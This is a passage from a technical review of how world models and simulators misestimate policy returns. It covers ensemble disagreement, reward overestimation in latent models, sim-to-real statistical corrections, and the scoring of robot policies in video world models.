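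| | Familiar start | Unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | low | high at first, then quickly as low as from a familiar start |
| Error in body position, no images after step 3 | grows steadily | grows steadily and stays larger |
| Error in body position, one-step predictions from corrected states | stays small | grows about as much as without images |

After the first few steps, disagreement in both versions of the model no longer showed which rollouts had started from a strange position, although the errors in body position still did.

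The bottom row shows that part of the problem lies outside the dynamics predictor. From the unfamiliar starts, predictions were poor even when the model received a new image at every step, so the encoder was probably encoding the images incorrectly. Some of the measured error could also come from the added decoder, which was trained on few examples of fallen robots. Berger and colleagues found the decoded positions largely consistent with the reconstructed images, so decoder error is less of a concern.

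### Why the disagreement falls

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the direction the model moves from each region. Rollouts from unfamiliar states curved back into familiar ones. The plot omits most of the 230-dimensional latent state, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the fall in disagreement.

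Suppose the warehouse cart has tipped over and leans at 80 degrees against a shelf. The logs contain almost no tipped carts. Assume that the model halves the lean at every step, and that the ensemble's disagreement about the next step is a tenth of the current lean:

| Step | Lean in the model | Real lean | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 80° | 0° | 8° |
| 1 | 40° | 80° | 40° | 4° |
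| 2 | 20° | 80° | 60° | 2° |
| 3 | 10° | 80° | 70° | 1° |
| 4 | 5° | 80° | 75° | 0.5° |

By step 4, the cart in the model is nearly upright, while the real cart is still leaning against the shelf. The networks' predictions of what the modeled cart will do next agree because the logs contain many upright carts.

By the step-by-step identity from the first section, the return gap comes from the early steps, where the model raised a cart that would have stayed down. The prediction at step 4 adds nothing to the gap, because a cart that leans 5 degrees really does settle upright and the prediction is therefore correct for the state it starts from. Low disagreement late in a rollout can thus correctly indicate that the late predictions are accurate without showing whether the rollout has already gone wrong. Berger and colleagues make a similar distinction in the abstract of the conference version,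 where they write that disagreement captures local uncertainty but does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long rollout.

A penalty like MOPO's adds up the disagreement over all steps, so it would still count the early ones, but the penalty might be too small. At step 0 the networks disagree by 8 degrees, but their average prediction is wrong by 40. For any ensemble, the members' average squared error equals the square of their spread plus the square of the error in their average prediction. Here that is 64 + 1,600, so disagreement accounts for less than 4% of the squared error. All the networks share the rest, perhaps because they all learned from upright carts.

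*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) gives another reason why networks in an ensemble share errors. If every network is too simple to represent the environment, more data will make them agree on the same wrong answer. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues found that a network that also predicts the size of its own errors, as MOPO's do, can signal this kind of error when methods designed for scarce data do not.

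The way Berger and colleagues trained their ensemble may add to the problem. Following common practice, they trained its five networks to predict the next recurrent state h, which the world model computes from the previous latent state and the action, without using the new image. If the networks agree, they have learned to imitate the world model's update, but this is only indirect evidence that the update matches the environment.

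### Rewards that are too high

To see how these errors affect the predicted reward, Berger and colleagues collected 1,000 rollouts with images and 1,000 without for each training run, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted rewards with the rewards earned there. The predictions were accurate with images but systematically too high without them.

They attribute this to the attractor. A trained agent spends much of its time doing the task well, so the familiar regions that rollouts return to often have high rewards. If the model turns a fallen walker into a running one, it also predicts a runner's reward. The conference abstract limits the claim to possible overestimation when the attractor regions correspond to well-rewarded behaviour.

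The return gap is probably smaller than the overestimate. The agent chose its actions in response to the imagined robot, and the simulated robot then repeated them regardless of its own state. A policy that could see the simulated robot stumble might recover, and so earn a higher real return than this test suggests.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports the reverse test for a driving agent, replaying the actions from 512 recorded trajectories in the latent model. The reward error again grew with rollout length, but the model underestimated the rewards. The direction of the bias may depend partly on whether the actions were chosen for the imagined or the real environment, though the tasks and models also differ.

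Fifty steps is also about three times the length of DreamerV3's 16-step practice rollouts. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a bound on the return error for a fixed sequence of actions. When errors neither shrink nor expand at each step, the bound grows with the square of the horizon, so going from 16 steps to 50 would raise its dynamics part about tenfold. The error is therefore likely to be smaller in ordinary Dreamer training than in these rollouts.

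### The low-dimensional comparison

For contrast, Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble that directly predicts physical quantities on a similar cheetah robot. Its unfamiliar rollout became unstable, and high disagreement accompanied the large errors.

The comparison is less controlled than the main experiment. The familiar and unfamiliar examples were chosen as the rollouts with the lowest and highest uncertainty, so the unfamiliar one was guaranteed to show high disagreement. It also had a large error, but the auditor needs to know whether large errors also occur where disagreement is low.

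The reset test by Lu and colleagues, which measured the true error at every step, is better evidence that the two tend to rise together. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) also defends disagreement as a sign of error in low-dimensional models, provided the networks have enough capacity. Its method, Infoprop, stops a rollout when uncertainty at one step is too high or when the running total of uncertainty passes a second threshold. The total still counts early doubtful steps after disagreement has dropped. With this method, a small unicycle robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world data and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. A running total would still miss errors that all the networks share.

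Berger and colleagues attribute the attractor to the way this type of latent model is built and trained, but they leave a formal analysis of the cause to future work. They think fixing it may require a different architecture, not just a better uncertainty estimate. Their results cover one family of recurrent models, and their categorical version leaves out DreamerV3's other changes.

Hansen and Wang (2026) got more encouraging results from a different architecture in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model like Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. One signal is how much the predicted next state varies when only the random noise used to generate it changes. Another is how much a predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again.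 Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the predicted images, after adjustment for how much the scene was moving.

These results are compatible with the attractor effect. Hansen and Wang compared one sequence with another, whereas Berger and colleagues tracked disagreement within a single rollout as the rollout moved away from the truth. The held-out sequences also came from recordings, and policies trained to score well in the model can be a harder test. Decoding and re-encoding would probably miss an attracted rollout, because a familiar state should come back unchanged even if it is the wrong state.

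### Imagined rewards in a maze

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a much larger reward error. DreamerV3 controlled a simulated four-legged robot in AntMaze, where rewards are so rare that the recorded experience contained almost none. The figures below are averages over five seeds. The ratio column shows the imagined reward divided by the replay reward (the reward in the recorded experience).

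| Training steps | Imagined reward | Replay reward | Difference | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 50 | 0.15 |

Khassanov's headline result is that imagined reward reaches about 50 times the real reward recorded in replay at 500,000 steps. But the ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, and the difference between the two rewards grew fifteenfold from then to 500,000 steps. A ratio is very sensitive to small changes in its denominator when the denominator is close to zero. If the replay reward at 100,000 steps had been 0.004 instead of 0.002, the ratio would have halved to 25, while the difference would have moved only from 0.098 to 0.096. If the replay reward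 had been zero, the ratio would have been infinite however small the imagined reward was.

The difference between imagined and replay reward is the better measure for an audit. Between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, imagined reward rose by 1.40 and replay reward by 0.028, so about 98% of the improvement in imagined reward came from error. This split between surviving and error-driven gain is approximate, because recorded experience includes the behaviour of older policies. It is safer to conclude that the agent had learned almost nothing useful, since its return in evaluation runs stayed below 0.05. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the difference between imagined and replay reward also stayed below 0.05, which suggests that the reward model went wrong for lack of examples.

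Khassanov also proposes the KL divergence between the prior and posterior states as an early warning. It collapsed about 50,000 steps before the reward difference appeared, and the two had a correlation of −0.91. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Across the rows of the table and the starting point, the reward difference has a correlation of 0.99 with the number of training steps and −0.86 with the KL divergence. The KL divergence also falls when the model simply gets better at predicting. It would be a useful warning only if it fell less in the runs with frequent rewards, where the reward difference stayed small.

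One of Khassanov's remedies puts more weight on the KL term once the divergence falls below 0.5. This would have no effect in the standard DreamerV3, because Hafner and colleagues replace the KL loss with a constant whenever it is below 1. The reported fourteenfold reduction from combining three remedies was predicted rather than measured.

### Obstacles that fade from the prediction

A latent rollout can also lose information that the agent needs. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained one recurrent world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. They added a probe, a small network that detects from the latent state whether there is an obstacle ahead. They applied the probe to 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, first to posterior states and then to states predicted up to 15 steps ahead.

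They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it rates a random obstacle sequence higher than a random clear one. Chance is 0.5.

| Latent state | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|
| Corrected by the image | 0.85 |
| Predicted 1 step ahead | 0.79 |
| Predicted 5 steps ahead | 0.77 |
| Predicted 10 steps ahead | 0.74 |
| Predicted 15 steps ahead | 0.71 |

Disagreement among five prediction networks did not distinguish the two kinds of sequence, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen. The networks seem to have made similar predictions in which the obstacle was fading. When the planner received the obstacles' exact coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided all 28. When Kwon and colleagues removed the coordinates and every mechanism that used them on one of the routes, the car avoided none of the nine obstacles.

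The probe was trained only on posterior states, so it may just be less accurate on predicted states. Kwon and colleagues argue that such a mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step rather than a steady decline. But predicted states can become less like posterior states with every step, so the mismatch could grow too. The study also had no labels for what should have been ahead at each predicted step, and in some rollouts the car may really have moved past the obstacle. Because the study used one trained model and three fixed routes, it is best read as an example of how disagreement can miss an error, and it cannot show how often that happens.

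### Reading a low disagreement score

Low disagreement means that the ensemble's networks make similar predictions from the states the rollout visits. In a low-dimensional model with enough capacity, this is moderate evidence that the individual steps are accurate. In a Dreamer-type model, it isn't enough to conclude that the rollout still matches the real environment, or that little of an improvement in simulated return comes from simulator error.

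High disagreement is more informative, particularly early in a rollout, but an average can hide it. In the tipped cart example, disagreement would average about 0.3 degrees over 50 steps, although it started at 8. The auditor should therefore ask for disagreement at every step.

A stronger check is to replay the audited policy's real runs in the model, as Kieto did with the battle game, but withhold the later images and compare the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. Comparing prior with posterior states would be easier but less reliable, because the encoder can encode unfamiliar images incorrectly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) similarly estimates the model's prediction errors while a robot is operating, and plans for the worst outcome those errors allow. This improved safety over existing methods in simulation and on hardware.

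## Estimating the gap from other simulators and a few real trials

Ensemble disagreement can be low even when the total return is badly wrong, so an auditor may prefer to work with the returns themselves. Training more policies in other simulators shows, without any real trials, how much a score depends on the simulators the agent trained in. Pairing a few real trials with simulated copies directly measures the gap between simulated and real returns.

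### A bias from sampled simulators

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) uses hand-written physics simulators. These need values for masses, friction coefficients and delays, which engineers know only roughly. Domain randomization draws these values from a plausible range, and each draw gives a different simulator. The agent then trains to maximise its average return over n of these simulators.

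The trained policy's average tends to be too high, because training favours whatever happens to work in those n simulators. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as

bias = E[highest average return in n sampled simulators] − highest expected return over all simulators

where the expectation E is over the random choice of the sample.

The bias is never negative. Muratore and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. That policy's score averages to its true expected return over all samples, so the highest score must average at least that much. This is the optimizer's curse again, with random sampling as the source of noise.

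Suppose half of the warehouse simulators have a dry floor and half have a wet one, and the cart can learn two policies:

| Policy | Return on a dry floor | Return on a wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Careful | 62 | 62 | 62 |

A cart trained in a single simulator learns the fast policy if the floor is dry and scores 90, or the careful policy if the floor is wet and scores 62. These scores average 76, but no policy averages more than 62 across all floors, so the bias is 14. With two simulators per sample, the bias falls to 7. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding simulators never increases the bias.

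### Testing a candidate against fresh references

Computing the bias exactly would require the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), instead estimates an upper bound on the optimality gap. This is the return that a policy loses, over all simulators, compared with the best policy. For the fast cart it is 62 − 60 = 2. SPOTA works in rounds:

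1. It samples some simulators (five in the first round) and trains a candidate policy in them.
2. It samples fresh simulators (one in the first round) and trains a reference policy in them, starting from a copy of the candidate. It does this 20 times.
3. It runs the candidate in each reference's simulators, with the same starting states and noise, and subtracts the candidate's return from the reference's.
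4. If a difference is negative, it tries the other references in that simulator. If none of them beats the candidate, it sets the difference to zero.
5. It resamples the differences 1,000 times to get a 95% upper confidence bound on their mean.
6. If the bound is at or below a chosen threshold, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it starts again with more simulators.

Each reference has an advantage because it is compared with the candidate in the same simulators it trained in. The estimated optimality gap is therefore too high on average, and if training always finds the best policy for its sample, the excess equals the simulation optimisation bias. Suppose the fast cart is the candidate and each reference trains in one simulator. A reference trained on a wet floor beats the candidate there by 32 points, and one trained on a dry floor ties with it there. The average is 16, which is the true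 optimality gap of 2 plus the bias of 14.

A single estimate can still be too low. For example, it would be zero if all the fresh floors happened to be dry. Poor reference policies also make the estimate too low. Muratore and colleagues consider this the method's most notable limitation, since their training algorithm can't guarantee a good solution. SPOTA also keeps training new candidates until one passes, which favours candidates whose bound is low by luck.

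An auditor instead needs to know how much the training score overstates the policy's performance. The fast cart scored 90 in training but averages 60 over all floors, so its score was 30 points too high, even though the policy is only 2 points worse than the best one. The auditor can measure this excess without any reference policies by running the finished policy in fresh simulators. The rest of the return gap is the difference between the average over all simulators and the real return, which simulation cannot measure.

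### Two balancing robots

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained every policy only in simulation. For comparison, they trained some policies using EPOpt, another method that randomizes the simulator, and others in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's parameter values.

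The policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of the 10 with the pole. The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt transferred in most cases.

This is good evidence for training in varied simulators, but it barely tests whether SPOTA's bound is accurate, because EPOpt's policies also transferred and EPOpt does not calculate such a bound. Testing the bound would require many policies with different bounds, to see whether those with lower bounds lose less return on the real machine.

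The procedure also takes a lot of compute because every round trains 21 policies. With these settings, only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into training the candidate.

### Errors that every simulator shares

SPOTA assumes that the real environment resembles one of the simulators it might sample. If every warehouse simulator, wet or dry, leaves out a shelf at the end of an aisle, the candidate and the references all learn to drive through the space where the shelf stands, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. The estimated optimality gap could be close to zero while the real cart crashes on every run, no matter how many simulators SPOTA samples.

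The pole-balancing experiment may contain a mild case. All the policies had a larger gap between simulation and reality on the pole-balancer than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect this was caused by effects that their simulators left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. They had varied the gear's radius but not its wear.

Using ensemble members as the sampled simulators would not avoid the problem, because models trained on the same logs can share errors, as with the tipped cart.

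In a follow-up, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) used real runs to choose the range of simulators. Their algorithm trains a policy, measures its average return over a few real runs, and uses the result to pick the range for the next policy. Real results therefore guide the training, but because of the optimizer's curse, an auditor would still need fresh real trials to measure the chosen policy's real return.

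### Fifty pairs and a thousand simulated trials

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 deliveries in random warehouse layouts, and the cart succeeds in 80% of them. They then pick 50 more layouts at random, and both simulate each one and build it on the real floor. On these 50 pairs, the cart succeeds in 76% of the simulated trials and 60% of the real ones. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 16 points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 80 − 16 = 64%.

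The same sum can be written as 60 + (80 − 76). In simulation, the cart did 4 points worse on the 50 layouts than on the 1,000, which suggests the 50 were slightly harder than average. To allow for this, the correction raises the real result from 60% to 64%.

The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 · √(σ_d²/n + σ_s²/N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the n paired differences and σ_s that of the N simulated scores. If σ_d is 0.5, the result is 1.96 · √(0.25/50 + 0.16/1,000), or about 14 points, so the real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

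Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the pairs, whose term under the square root is about 30 times as large as the other. Another 50 pairs would narrow the interval from 14.1 points to about 10, while a million more simulated deliveries would narrow it only to 13.9.

The 50 real trials alone give 60%, plus or minus 13.6 points, so the simulator adds no precision in this example. A standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to about 14 pairs with different outcomes, for example 11 in which only the simulated cart succeeded and 3 in which only the real one did. If the real cart had never succeeded where the simulated one failed, there would be only 8 such pairs, and the interval would shrink to about 10.5 points either way. Matching that with real trials alone would take about 84 runs.

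The auditor can estimate the return gap without the 1,000 deliveries. The estimate is the mean difference within the pairs, 80 − 64 = 16 points. The large sample helps only in estimating the real success rate.

Survey statisticians have long called this calculation the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using machine-learning predictions. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the real measurements correct their average, but inaccurate predictions widen the interval.

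### A robot arm with 120 toy objects

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the correction, in a framework called SureSim, to a real robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also copied the robot, cameras, table and background into a physics simulator. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

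They tested two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each evaluation used 60 pairs, plus up to 700 further simulated objects for the tomato policy or about 2,100 for π0. They repeated the calculation on 100 random selections of pairs and compared the resulting 90% confidence intervals with those from real trials alone.

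| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The correction helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores. In the last row, π0 scored 0.98 on average, so its real scores varied little and the simulator's errors only added noise. A simulator can therefore be useless for this correction even if it ranks different policies correctly.

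The full width of the interval for the tomato policy fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The estimated saving, using the variances in the formula above, is more than 40% of real trials. The actual saving is smaller because Badithela and colleagues used intervals with a guarantee for small samples, while the formula uses an approximation that is accurate only for large ones. The guarantee is probably worth the extra width for an auditor with 60 trials.

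Pairs can disagree by chance even in a good simulator, because small changes in lighting or position can turn a success into a failure. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both trials and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. An auditor can do the same without running more real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction in a benchmark for fine manipulation. It builds its simulated copies of real scenes with Gaussian splatting, a 3D reconstruction method.

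### How much weight to give the simulator

In the cart example, full correction gave a slightly wider interval than no correction. *PPI++* (2023) offers a compromise, which multiplies the adjustment from simulation by a weight λ:

estimate = real mean + λ · (mean of large simulated sample − simulated mean of pairs)

The estimate uses only the real trials when λ = 0 and applies the full correction when λ = 1. The best λ grows with the covariance between real and simulated results. For the 50 cart pairs, with 11 and 3 disagreements, it is about 0.44. The estimate becomes 60 + 0.44 × 4, or about 62%, and the interval shrinks to 12.5 points.

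With small samples, this tuning can do worse than one of the extremes, because the same few pairs are also used to estimate how good the simulator is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *No Free Lunch*, whereas *PPI++* describes tuning as essentially never worse than either extreme. For normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation, tuning beats real trials alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

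Mani and colleagues also found that the interval tends to be too narrow if the same pairs are used to set the weight and measure the uncertainty. One remedy is to split the pairs in half, choose a weight on each half and apply it to the other. This raises the required correlation to 0.21 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 20. An auditor with 20 pairs and no prior evidence that the simulator is good should probably ignore it and report the average of the real trials.

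### Correcting a model with another policy's logs

When the auditor cannot run the new policy in the real environment at all, as in the hospital example, a related method can correct the model with real data collected under a different policy. Jiang and Li (2015) extended this method from single decisions to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

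Suppose the old cart policy took one corner fast on a quarter of its trips, and the new policy would take it fast on three quarters. The model predicts 6 points for a fast corner and 5 for a slow one, so it values the new policy at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75. In the logs, slow corners earned the predicted 5 points, but fast ones earned only 4.

Fast corners are three times as common under the new policy, so each logged fast corner gets a weight of 3. The doubly robust estimate for a logged trip is the model's value plus the weight times the recorded reward minus the predicted reward. This is 5.75 + 3 × (4 − 6) = −0.25 for a fast trip and 5.75 for a slow trip. A quarter of the logged trips were fast, so the average is 4.25, which is what the new policy would earn and 1.5 points less than the model's estimate.

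For a longer task, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it adds the model's value for the state to a weighted correction:

estimate(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [r_t + γ · estimate(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here ρ_t is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and V̂ and Q̂ are the model's values for the state and for the action in that state. If the logs came from running the new policy, as with the warehouse pairs, every ρ_t is 1 and the corrections need no reweighting.

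The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where the weights must be estimated as well as the model. With enough data, the estimate is then unbiased if either the weights or the model is right. Jiang and Li assumed the weights were known and used the model to reduce noise.

The weights multiply from step to step, which limits the method on long tasks. Ten steps with a weight of 3 each give a combined weight of 59,049, so one trip could dominate the average. Importance sampling, the older method, applies the weights to the rewards. The doubly robust estimate applies them only to the model's errors, so a good model reduces the noise in the estimate.

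In Jiang and Li's tests on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than importance sampling for all four policies. On a sailing task, a weighted form of importance sampling matched it for two of the four. Jiang and Li also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased method can remove the noise from random state changes, even with perfect value estimates. The logs must also contain the actions that the new policy takes. If the old cart never took the corner fast, reweighting its logs can't show what would happen if it did.

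### When a correction is valid

The pairs must come from the same distribution as the large simulated sample. Suppose the simulator's scores are 5 points too high in wide aisles and 27 points too high in narrow ones, and the 1,000 simulated layouts contain equal numbers of each. The correct adjustment is 16 points. If staff build only wide aisles because they are easier to set up, the adjustment is 5 points, and the estimate is 11 points too high however many pairs they run.

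Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. Their additional simulated objects came from an online repository, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the repository's. Because of that difference, the correction lowers the real score from 0.825 to about 0.78, on the assumption that the paired objects were easier than average. This adjustment is a mistake if the repository simply contains a harder kind of object.

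Engineers must also stop changing the simulator and the policy before the real trials begin. If they adjust the simulator until it matches the 50 pairs, the measured gap will be close to zero on those pairs but may be larger elsewhere. Jiang and Li likewise require that the data for the estimate was not used to produce the policy.

If engineers check an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every real trial and stop when they like the answer, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulated and real results in intervals that stay valid at every check, so a team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They demonstrate the method on synthetic examples.

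A correction applies only to the policy that produced the pairs. Suppose further training raises the cart's simulated success rate from 80% to 95%. Subtracting the old 16 points would give 79%, but if the cart has learned to use the simulator's errors, the gap has grown. The auditor therefore needs new pairs with the later policy. The gain due to simulator error is the later policy's mean gap (simulated minus real) minus the earlier policy's mean gap.

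This estimate is less precise than either mean difference. With 50 pairs per policy and a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval is about 20 points either way, so an error-driven gain of 15 points would be hard to tell from zero. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way takes about 190 pairs per policy. Testing both policies on the same layouts may reduce that number, because an error that affects both policies equally in a given layout cancels out.

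## Robot policies scored and trained in video world models

Paired trials measure the gap for one policy at a time. A team with a dozen policies and one robot often wants to know instead whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested this for robots that navigate to a given point indoors. They scanned a lab, built a replica of it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine policies in both places. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so simulated scores barely predicted how well the robot would do.

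The main cause was that a simulated robot slid along a wall it hit instead of stopping, and the trained policies exploited this to take shortcuts through spaces that a real robot can't cross. After Kadian and colleagues adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. That figure may be slightly inflated, because they chose the settings to raise it.

Habitat's sliding came from a collision rule that engineers could find and change. Many newer evaluators generate the robot's camera images with a neural network, which has no such rule to inspect.

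### How a video model scores a policy

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To score one in a video world model, the evaluator starts with an image of a scene. The policy chooses a short series of movements, the video model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movements. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) judges whether the robot completed the task.

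The score can be wrong because the video shows something that would not have happened, or because the judge misreads the video. An auditor can test the judge separately on videos with known outcomes. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which describes an early version of the method now called WorldGym, reports such a test of GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed about 5% of the successes in videos from a physics simulator and about 19% in videos of real robots, and it rarely marked a failure as a success. But none of these videos were generated by a world model, so the test doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4o judges videos in which objects vanish or change shape, as they can in generated video.

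### Correlation, rank violation and bias

Studies of these evaluators mostly report two measures. If policy i has real success rate Rᵢ and simulated success rate Sᵢ, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or rank violation. For each policy, the evaluator finds all the policies that the simulator misranks relative to it and takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any of them, or zero if there are none. The rank violation is the average of these values.

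Neither measure includes the mean bias, which is the average of Sᵢ − Rᵢ, or the average return gap. Suppose three policies succeed in 10%, 30% and 50% of real trials, and three simulators score them as follows:

| Simulator | Scores | Correlation | Rank violation | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 points | 40%, 60%, 80% | 1 | 0 | +30 points |
| Doubles every rate | 20%, 60%, 100% | 1 | 0 | +30 points |
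| Swaps the two best | 40%, 80%, 60% | 0.5 | 13 points | +30 points |

Simulated success rates can therefore correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far too high. The simulator that adds 30 points still measures improvement correctly because its gap is constant, but half of any gain in the simulator that doubles every rate is error. All three measures are identical for these two simulators, but the slope of a line through the points is 1 for the one that adds 30 points and 2 for the one that doubles.

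### Familiar and unfamiliar movements

Quevedo, Liang and Yang trained one video model on recordings of many real robots and on runs from LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks in a physics simulator. They used it to score OpenVLA, a publicly available policy whose own LIBERO runs were part of the video model's training data. They also scored copies of OpenVLA with random noise added to their movements. They checked these scores against the policies' actual success in LIBERO.

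| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Score in video model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | −22 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72% | 56% | −16 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% | −28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47% | 16% | −31 |
| OpenVLA, average of the four | 66.5% | 42.3% | −24.2 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% | +41 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% | +22 |
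| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% | +12 |

The model underrated the familiar policy and overrated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it still preserves rankings. This is true within each group, with correlations of 0.98 for the four sets of tasks and 0.96 for the three noise levels.

The conclusion fails when the two groups are combined. The model gave the copy with the least noise a score of 50% and the ordinary policy an average of 42%, although the noisy copy almost never succeeded in LIBERO. Across the ordinary policy and its three noisy copies, the correlation is only 0.47 and the rank violation is 29 points. The 50% score has a standard error of 15 points, so the copy could have scored higher by chance, but the scores still did not show a real difference of 57 points.

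### Comparisons with real robots

Other groups have compared video models with real trials. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot. They scored eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the 8-second videos. The simulated trials gave an accurate ranking of the versions, but success rates were lower than in the real trials.

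They also edited the starting images to add a new background, small or large soft toys as distractions, or an unfamiliar object to handle, then recreated the edited scenes in the lab. For their best policy, predicted and real success under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06, or 6 points. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

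The same system can also be used to search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and it did the same in a staged test with props. This use doesn't depend on accurate success rates, because each failure can be confirmed in a real test. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, since the video model may be unable to generate the relevant accident.

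In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlation with real-robot results. They took starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots, and ran eight of its policies in a video model. The policies' scores across 4,186 generated videos had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

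The correlation of 0.989 is based on scores of 0 to 5 points that GPT-4o gave each video, with partial credit if the video model itself broke down. A policy received 1 point if the breakdown came while the robot was approaching the object, 3 if on contact, and 4 if during handling. Without this credit, a policy would lose points whenever the video model made an object disappear. The correlation was 0.901 with plain success rates, and 0.944 with the points system when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

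With only eight policies, the correlation estimates are imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.94 to 0.998 for the headline correlation and 0.54 to 0.98 for the correlation based on success rates. The points also have no direct equivalent in real success rates, so the correlation can't show whether scores are inflated. A policy trained on this score could get 4 points out of 5 by touching the object in a way that makes the video model fail.

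In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the openly available video model Ctrl-World much less reliable. They ran robot policies in it and had people judge the videos. The model often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, and it misranked the policies, with a rank violation of 0.22. This means that the largest real-score gap between a policy and any other it was misranked against averaged 22 points.

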